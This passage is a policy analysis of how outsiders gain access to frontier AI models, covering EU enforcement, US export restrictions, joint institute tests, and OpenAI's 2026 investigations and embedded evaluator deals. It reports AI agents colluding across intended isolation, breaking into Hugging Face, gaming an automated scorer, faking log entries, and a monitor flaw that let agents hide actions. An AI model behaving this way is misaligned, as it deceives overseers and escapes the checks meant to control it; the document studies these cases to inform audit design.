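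The developer gets a much closer look at the evidence. When the Commission plans a fine, it sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can also name a few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts to read the Commission's file, normally without redactions. They may have to read some of it on the Commission's premises, and they must not show it to their client. If one of them takes a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they have to tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have the documents.

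These readers are the closest thing in the EU system to outside auditors of the regulator's conclusions. They can check whether the transcripts support the finding and whether the expert tested the right version. But the company under investigation hires them, and it will not pay them to argue that the Commission was too lenient. They also have no right to see the Commission's or the panel's internal documents, so if an official had written a note disputing the expert's method, as some OPCW inspectors did over Douma, the readers might never learn of it.

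An international body could adopt the same arrangement but let member states as well as developers nominate readers, who would work under the same secrecy terms and report only whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A state that suspected leniency could then have the file checked too.

### The Code of Practice and its exceptions

The Commission's own evaluations are meant for doubtful cases. For routine testing, the EU relies on developers to hire external evaluators under a voluntary Code of Practice, which helps developers demonstrate compliance with the Act. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers external evaluators. Meta did not sign, though the Act still applies to it.

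Signatories to the Code must have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI (*Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025). They must give these evaluators adequate access, for example to activations, gradients, output scores, the model's written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice.

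A developer can do without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when it cannot secure any after reasonable efforts, which is realistic while so few people can do the work. The second is when the new model is as safe as an earlier one. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets three conditions for this second exception. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, and must not know of any difference in its design or behaviour that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on suitable "light-weight benchmarks", apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk.

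The developer judges all this itself, with a safety margin for uncertainty. Light benchmarks are a weak basis for the judgement, since the experiments on unlearned biology showed that a model can hold much knowledge that tests don't reveal. Gradual change may also be a problem, because a model that has completed the Code's full risk process can become the reference for the next one. A series of small increases could then add up without an outsider seeing any of them. This matters less for flagship models, which usually score well above their predecessors and so fail the comparison with the reference model.

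The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. This seems to allow a firm to do paid work for a developer, but not to depend on that developer for its income. The Commission's rules for its own experts are stricter because they cover recent contracts with *any* provider. A firm that tested a model for OpenAI in the spring might therefore have trouble qualifying to test a Google model for the Commission in the autumn. The stricter rule protects independence, but it reduces the already small number of eligible evaluators, and an international body would be recruiting from the same group.

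### What the Commission has used so far

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the implementing rules took effect eight days later. On 26 August, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. A spokesman said the requests concerned safety, security and how the companies train their models. This was the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act, so it had not compelled access to a model by then. It is unclear whether any replies led to an evaluation in the autumn.

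The slow start fits the European Commission's description of technical dialogues with providers, which it has held since 2025, as a "first tool of choice". The Commission may also lack the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Outside experts could make up some of the shortage, but AI Office staff would still have to choose them, draft the access decision and understand their findings.

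The EU is therefore good evidence that a group of states can write a law giving outside experts access to model weights, but it does not yet show that such a law works against a developer that resists.

### The American restrictions of 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after the company unveiled them. The order led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone. Anthropic said the government had acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, its main cloud provider, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let the model discover and potentially exploit software flaws (Associated Press, 2026).

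When the administration lifted the restrictions at the end of June, Fable 5 became widely available, but Mythos 5, the more powerful model, was restored only to American organisations that the federal government had approved. In the same week, OpenAI said it was temporarily limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request. Trump had also signed an executive order that let federal agencies examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was described as voluntary.

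The facts of the September dispute over Britain's AISI are harder to establish, because much of the reporting relies on unnamed sources. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays reports by Politico and the Financial Times. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* is a Reuters story about a Telegraph report, and NDTV Profit carries a Bloomberg story that includes the British minister's remarks.

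| Date | Event | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without a prior test by AISI | AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee's chair that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access | UK officials told the Financial Times of a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies |
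| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | AISI said only that it continued to work closely with the US government and both companies | Politico's sources said the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to wait until US authorities had tested the models |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the US has reversed its request | Spokespersons for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment to Reuters | The Telegraph's account of the reversal |
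| 12 October | Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announces the outcome in a speech | Narayan said Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" for AISI before release | – |

Britain has confirmed that AISI has access, but in these accounts no named American official confirmed the request or its withdrawal. By saying "retain", Narayan also avoided admitting that Britain had lost anything. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

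A senior US official, quoted anonymously by Politico, said the reason for testing first was that "they're American companies" and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". These reasons concern ownership and habit more than safety. A security reason is also plausible, since a model with new hacking skills would interest any intelligence service, and a government may want to know what it is sharing before giving others access. But AISI belongs to a close ally and had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release without any reported leak.

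The official described a sequence of access, not a ban, which fits de Zoete's statement that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The sequence can still amount to a refusal. If a developer finishes a model 30 days before launch and federal agencies use all 30 days, foreign testers get the model on the same day as customers.

The two American measures also differ in legal form. The June order was binding, but the September restriction, which some reports called a block, was apparently a request. A company could in theory have declined it, though a developer that needs federal approval for its customers is unlikely to refuse. An informal request is also harder for a treaty body to deal with than an order, because there may be no document to challenge and no official who admits making the decision.

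### If Brussels demands what Washington forbids

If the European Commission ordered an American developer to give a German expert access to a model's weights, and the US Commerce Department forbade it, the developer would have to break one law or the other. EU fines are large, but violating American export law can lead to prison as well as fines, and the company's staff, offices and data centres are mostly in the United States. The developer would probably obey the Commerce Department and either pay the EU fine or withdraw the model from Europe.

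The American government can also take a model out of the Commission's reach by keeping it off the EU market. The AI Act applies to models on that market, and from the end of June Mythos 5 was available only to approved American organisations. The Commission would have had little legal basis to examine it, although a theft of its weights could have harmed Europeans as much as anyone. A treaty would have the same gap if its inspection rights depended on where a model is on sale. It could avoid this by basing those rights on a model's capabilities or the computing used to train it.

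### What export control means for an international staff

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department administers, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Lawyers call this a deemed export. It can happen when a visitor reads a document or hears an explanation. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

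The rule applies only to technology that the government has decided to control. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule adding the weights of the most powerful closed models to the control list, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would drop that rule. The department can also impose an immediate licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Nvidia's advanced chips in 2022. An international body could therefore lose lawful access to a model overnight.

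The body might send six evaluators to a laboratory in San Francisco: an American, a Briton, an Indian, a Kenyan, a Brazilian and a Chinese. If the training records they need are subject to export controls, the developer may need a licence for each of the five foreigners. The government might approve the Briton quickly, refuse the Chinese evaluator and take months over the other three, so that it would in effect select the team.

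The body could accept this and choose its teams by nationality, but countries whose experts were excluded would have little reason to trust the reports. It could instead limit the whole team to what its least trusted member may see, which would weaken the audit. A mixed team could also divide the work, with licensed members running the tests and the rest checking the questions and scores, provided the scores are not controlled. Like the US, the EU selects by nationality, reserving four-fifths of its scientific panel for Europeans.

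Export rules have traditionally dealt more with transferring technology and software than with using a service over the internet. Black-box access is therefore usually easier to allow than access to weights or training methods. The June order, however, barred foreigners from using the models at all, which ruled out even black-box tests.

### Immunity, clearance and testing on the host's soil

Treaty immunities usually protect international officials from prosecution for their official work, and the organisation's files from search, but they do not give officials the right to receive anything. In the San Francisco example, immunity might protect the Kenyan evaluator who read a controlled document, but the developer that showed it would still have exported it without a licence. The developer's lawyers would therefore refuse access whatever passport the visitor held. External auditors may not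 even have immunity unless the treaty extends it to them, because they work for another organisation.

Security clearance is a government's decision that it can trust a person with classified information. The United States gives full clearances only to its own citizens and limited access to a few foreigners in special cases, but it has agreements with allies to share classified material with people they have cleared. Such agreements can work for AISI but not for a body that includes China, because neither the United States nor China would accept the other's vetting. Clearance also does not replace an export licence. A government that dislikes an audit can end it by cancelling the auditor's clearance, if it has the power to do so.

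Testing on the host's soil keeps the weights in the country, which removes the most serious objection. The deemed-export problem remains, because the rule is meant for foreigners who learn something inside the United States. The host also still controls visas. The arrangement works better when combined with the technical methods described earlier. If the evaluators' program runs inside protected hardware and they receive only scores, they learn very little that the government would want to control. They would still need permission to use the model, and they could not look through training records this way.

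The legal remedy is an exemption in the host's own law. American export rules already exempt certain goods and software sent to the IAEA and the OPCW for official inspections. For AI, the founding treaty could require each host to issue a standing licence that covers the body's accredited staff and auditors of every nationality, for listed kinds of access. The host could keep a right to object to an individual within a fixed number of days, and the body would record each objection in its public report. To suspend the whole licence, a host would have to give public written notice, so the other members would know that any verdict on its models rested on older evidence.

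## Access as it has been granted in practice

So far, no regulator is reported to have forced a developer to give an outsider access to a frontier model. Outsiders have gained access by agreement, either through joint tests by national institutes or through visits to AI companies, mostly OpenAI. The value of this access depends on which models and records the outsiders saw, whether they could question staff, how long they had, what they could publish, and who chose and paid them.

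### Joint tests by national institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of AI institutes, comes closest to multinational practice. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members have run at least three joint exercises.

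The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test in November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called it a "proof-of-concept" for international testing. The institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it was given. They concluded that small differences in method, or in how engineers had compressed the model to run faster, could affect the scores.

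The second exercise compared how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The testers used human reviewers and AI models to judge the answers, and their judgments sometimes differed.

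The same three countries led the third exercise, on AI agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the exercise as covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). This time some of the tested models were closed, but the testers took their tasks from public benchmarks and focused more on methods than scores.

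None of this required companies to disclose secrets. The institutes mostly used models anyone could download and tests anyone could read, so they did not need internal records or interviews with a developer's staff. Governments paid for the work, and the institutes published the methods. The exercises are therefore good evidence that institutes on several continents can agree on a test and compare the results, but not that they would show each other an unreleased model. The United States led the first exercise but does not appear in the Australian list of participants for the second, or in the list for the third in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

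Differences between testers matter for anyone who audits an international body. If an auditor repeats one of the body's tests and gets a score five points lower, the cause could be a careless inspector, a compressed copy of the model, a different translation or a stricter judge. The auditor would need the body's exact settings and model version before treating the gap as a fault.

The network completed its first best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI (2026). Members had also agreed on principles for reporting. In UK AISI's summary, evaluators should give enough detail for others to replicate their results, explain their uncertainties, and check transcripts for mistakes. An evaluator who has signed a company's confidentiality agreement may not be free to give that much detail.

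### Two visits to OpenAI in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR soon called for companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's own investigation. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an inquiry, and the investigators were in its offices that evening, though OpenAI had no legal duty to admit them. Goyal and colleagues point out that the incident did not even trigger California's reporting law, which focuses narrowly on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

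The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), confirms the limits that Goyal and colleagues list and adds much detail about how they worked.

METR and Redwood also examined the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, in a separate pilot at the company that summer. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes the pilot's terms.

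| | Hugging Face inquiry | Monitoring pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Models or systems | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model in the attack | The monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July |
| Records | 1.2 million message-board entries and about 1,300 agent transcripts | Internal code and documentation |
| Staff | Nine researchers | Some technical staff |
| Time | Three investigators, six days over three visits | Two researchers, between 21 July and 11 August |
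| Publication | A detailed report, from which OpenAI could redact anything non-public | A broad summary, which OpenAI could also redact |
| Choice and payment | OpenAI invited them and gave about $400,000 of free computing credits, but no fee | By agreement with OpenAI; METR says it takes no payment from AI companies |

The inquiry covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement left out subjects that a regulator would probably have started with: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat, and how training had produced the behaviour.

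The investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but outsiders could only read what the model had done, not test whether it would do it again. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and wait for OpenAI to supply it.

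On their first two visits, the investigators worked with an incomplete set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators flagged the gaps, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every agent that had used the main message board and produced 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set.

METR then checked the new set of transcripts against a second record, the message board. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its set had written well over 95% of the messages. Many transcripts had small gaps, so it estimated that the set covered a little over 90% of activity on the board. Both records came from OpenAI, and agents had gained administrator rights over part of the system before the company copied the board.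 A person or an agent could in theory have altered it, though METR thought this unlikely. The check was still much better than taking the company's selection on trust.

From these records, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had first reported that its agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. At least 96 transcripts contained commands that an agent had faked, apparently as small trials. An auditor who relies on an AI system's logs therefore has to consider that the system may have tampered with them.

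They answered OpenAI's own question by finding that the test had contributed, because the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the required way. That finding suits OpenAI better than an answer about safeguards would have, though it seems well supported.

The investigation's main weakness was its reliance on AI to read the evidence. Some transcripts ran to many millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol missed data, reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist, and gave a misleadingly mild account of at least one malicious act. METR found no clear case of lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one. A second reading by another company's model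 would have been a useful check, although OpenAI would probably have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor.

OpenAI also limited what the public could read. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version. The investigators paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context on how it had trained and used the main model. According to a statement on the first page, it cut nothing else important to the conclusions.

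RBC-Ukraine reported that OpenAI changed the report's structure and tone. According to METR, the investigators made those edits themselves after reading the company's comments. That is only somewhat better than having the company rewrite the text, because the investigators also disclosed a worry that a harsh report could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that this worry had affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. A list of redactions would not reveal this kind of pressure. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI's terms and asked for the sort of access that American air-accident investigators have, with a law to compel it after serious incidents.

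In the monitoring pilot, the outside evaluators had more time and could read the company's code, but they could publish much less. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a summary was made public on 22 October. The evaluators had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them that it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The Straits Times reports that they also could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. There is a fair case for keeping details of the weaknesses secret, since they would help anyone trying to evade the monitor, but acknowledging that a redaction had been made would have been of little use to an attacker.

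The two researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. This arrangement relies less on the evaluator's own security, which can otherwise be the weak point. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes security tests and audits at least once a year, and automatic escalation of alerts left unresolved for 12 hours. Those measures are sensible for a non-profit, but a government would probably want more before letting a frontier model's weights leave the developer's premises.

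### The September pledges and their conditions

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and then OpenAI's Sam Altman said their companies would take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for a time, and give them access to internal systems similar to an employee's.

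Within a week, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of testing organisations that includes METR and AVERI, published conditions for accepting the offer. Its letter of 18 September asked that evaluators have the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as a company's own assessors, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). It also asked that evaluators be able to reach the board, publish their results and work without fear of retaliation, and that each company admit several evaluators with different specialities. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed the letter, and the number of signatories later passed 200. The Forum's members would benefit from these terms, but the terms are close to what financial auditors would expect.

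The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document. It describes four layers of control: a company's own monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors who receive the reports. National Law Review calls external auditing the accord's most interesting feature but notes that the text doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, how independent the auditor must be, which methods to use, whether to publish the results, or whether the government will choose or approve auditors. It also notes that the accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it.

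That left the details to private negotiation. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. A month earlier, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position towards some evaluators.

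Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The terms of its summer monitoring pilot had been stricter. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in business, but in an audit they let the company decide which evidence readers see.

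Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When Reuters reported on the talks, the two were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. If Anthropic regards Faculty as new, Faculty's reports will need Anthropic's approval. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that Accenture also has a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. The firms' press releases did not mention a possible conflict of interest. An embedded team could still do honest work, but Accenture would lose money if the team's findings put customers off.

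Lack of time is the worst difficulty for evaluators who stay outside the company. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four. It cut the scope of its tests to fit. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Charnock and colleagues, who set a minimum of 20 working days even for their shallowest level of access, had warned in January that short evaluations reduce rigour and confidence.

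### OpenAI's agreements of November

On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations for a first phase of embedded work (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The terms below come mainly from OpenAI's and Apollo Research's announcements, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it gets to see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
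| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers | Two reports, after redaction |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
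| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Saved versions of the model, records of its training and tests, and monitoring records | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected released and unreleased models, the tests and their results, safety documents and some researchers | Findings, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

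Apollo's engagement is the longest of those with a known length, with six people working for four months. Transluce has six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and has a preliminary agreement for a second, broader study of OpenAI's monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code.

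These terms allow much more than an ordinary pre-release test. An outsider who can compare saved versions of a model from different stages of training might see when an unwanted behaviour first appeared, which nobody could learn from the finished model alone. Apollo's publication terms are also firmer than those of the summer. OpenAI may remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

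OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope it agreed with METR was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. According to Mowshowitz, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents and had used Hugging Face as its example. Under the agreement, METR studies a single training run. If the worst behaviour occurred in another run, or in a model that employees were already using, METR might never see it.

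Critics objected most loudly to the limits on access to employees and internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

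Both restrictions are more serious because Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo would need a written record, and the most likely one is a chat between colleagues that day, which Apollo cannot read. Apollo could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement and explain how that limited its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the engineer had said.

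OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and there is a process for getting statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on assurance, said it was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under study. This is a fair defence of the individual projects, since an assessor probably needs checkpoints more than chat messages to find out whether a training run went wrong. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about the pledge, because employees can usually talk to their colleagues without permission.

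Some of the sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly. Dismissed employees may have grievances, but few outsiders know as much as Korbak about what the investigators asked for. According to Mowshowitz, the dismissals ostensibly concerned information shared during outside work on safety. Whether or not they were justified, the dismissals may lead employees on the approved list to say less.

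Mowshowitz also objects that none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. On this view, OpenAI has mostly hired evaluators and still has no auditor. Goodfire is the clearest example of an evaluator. The main readers of its work are OpenAI's own researchers, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, so Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Transluce is closer to an auditor because it examines OpenAI's tests and not just its models. Its planned second stage would also cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

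Two of the four organisations have close ties to the September letter. METR belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, and Transluce's head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs it. Two months after the Forum made its request, both accepted less than it had asked for. They may have reasoned that accepting limited access would make it easier to win more later. METR's experience over the summer gives this some support, since its two-day visit grew to six days once it could show what was missing. Their acceptance also fits the view of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project. He told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

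Even the shortest of these engagements would run until late December if it started on the day of the announcement. Most of the evidence on the November programme so far therefore comes from its published terms. Apollo's two reports will be a better test of how OpenAI uses its right to redact.

### What carries over to an international body

The investigators' check on their transcripts would work almost anywhere, because it requires only two records of the same events. An auditor of an international incident registry could ask developers for the reports they had filed, pick 100 at random and look for them in the registry. If all 100 were there, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of the listed reports were missing. The check relies on developers listing their reports honestly, but they would have little reason to hide reports they had already filed.

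The right to return matters just as much. Had the Hugging Face inquiry ended after two days, as planned, it would have rested on about a fifth of the transcripts it eventually used. A treaty that allowed one fixed visit a year would create the same problem, and the body under audit would know how long it had to withhold records. The auditor should be able to return until a check of this kind shows that the records are reasonably complete.

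Auditors of an international body would also need their own computing budget. The investigators used about $400,000 of credits in six days and repeatedly needed OpenAI to raise its limits on how fast they could use them. A host that supplies an auditor's computing can slow the audit without formally refusing anything. A separate budget would also pay for a second AI model to read the transcripts, though the body would have to run it on secure machines.

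Apollo's right to report a refusal is worth copying word for word. If an official told the auditor that inspectors had ignored a bad result, the director might decline to confirm it, as a company might, but the auditor could at least report that the director had declined. An auditor of an international body should also be free to choose whom to interview, because the most important evidence is likely to be about how officials reached a decision. Limiting interviews to an approved list would therefore do more damage than it would in a study of one training run.

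Other parts of the record apply only when the host is a company. METR worried about deterring developers because developers could stop inviting outsiders. An auditor with a treaty right of access would not have that worry, but might still go easy on the body it audits if it hoped for a second term. The IAEA addresses this by limiting its External Auditor to a single term.

Redaction would probably be harder to settle. OpenAI decided which of its own secrets to remove, and the investigators could argue with it directly. When a body inspects other developers' models, the developer, its government and the body itself might each want something different removed from the same page. The network's joint exercises don't show how to resolve this, because the participants had so little to hide from each other. A joint laboratory would be more like OpenAI in this respect.

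OpenAI could also act quickly. It gave METR access on the same day they reached an agreement, while its own investigation was still under way. A body whose governing council had to approve each visit might take months, and by then staff would have moved on and logs might be gone. Its auditors would need standing permission, agreed before anything went wrong.

An international body would also lack some of the companies' reasons for letting outsiders in. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI made their pledges during a period of public alarm, when both were seeking trillion-dollar valuations, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer within days. An international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI would have no competitor to match and no shares to sell. Pressure for an audit would probably have to come from its member states.
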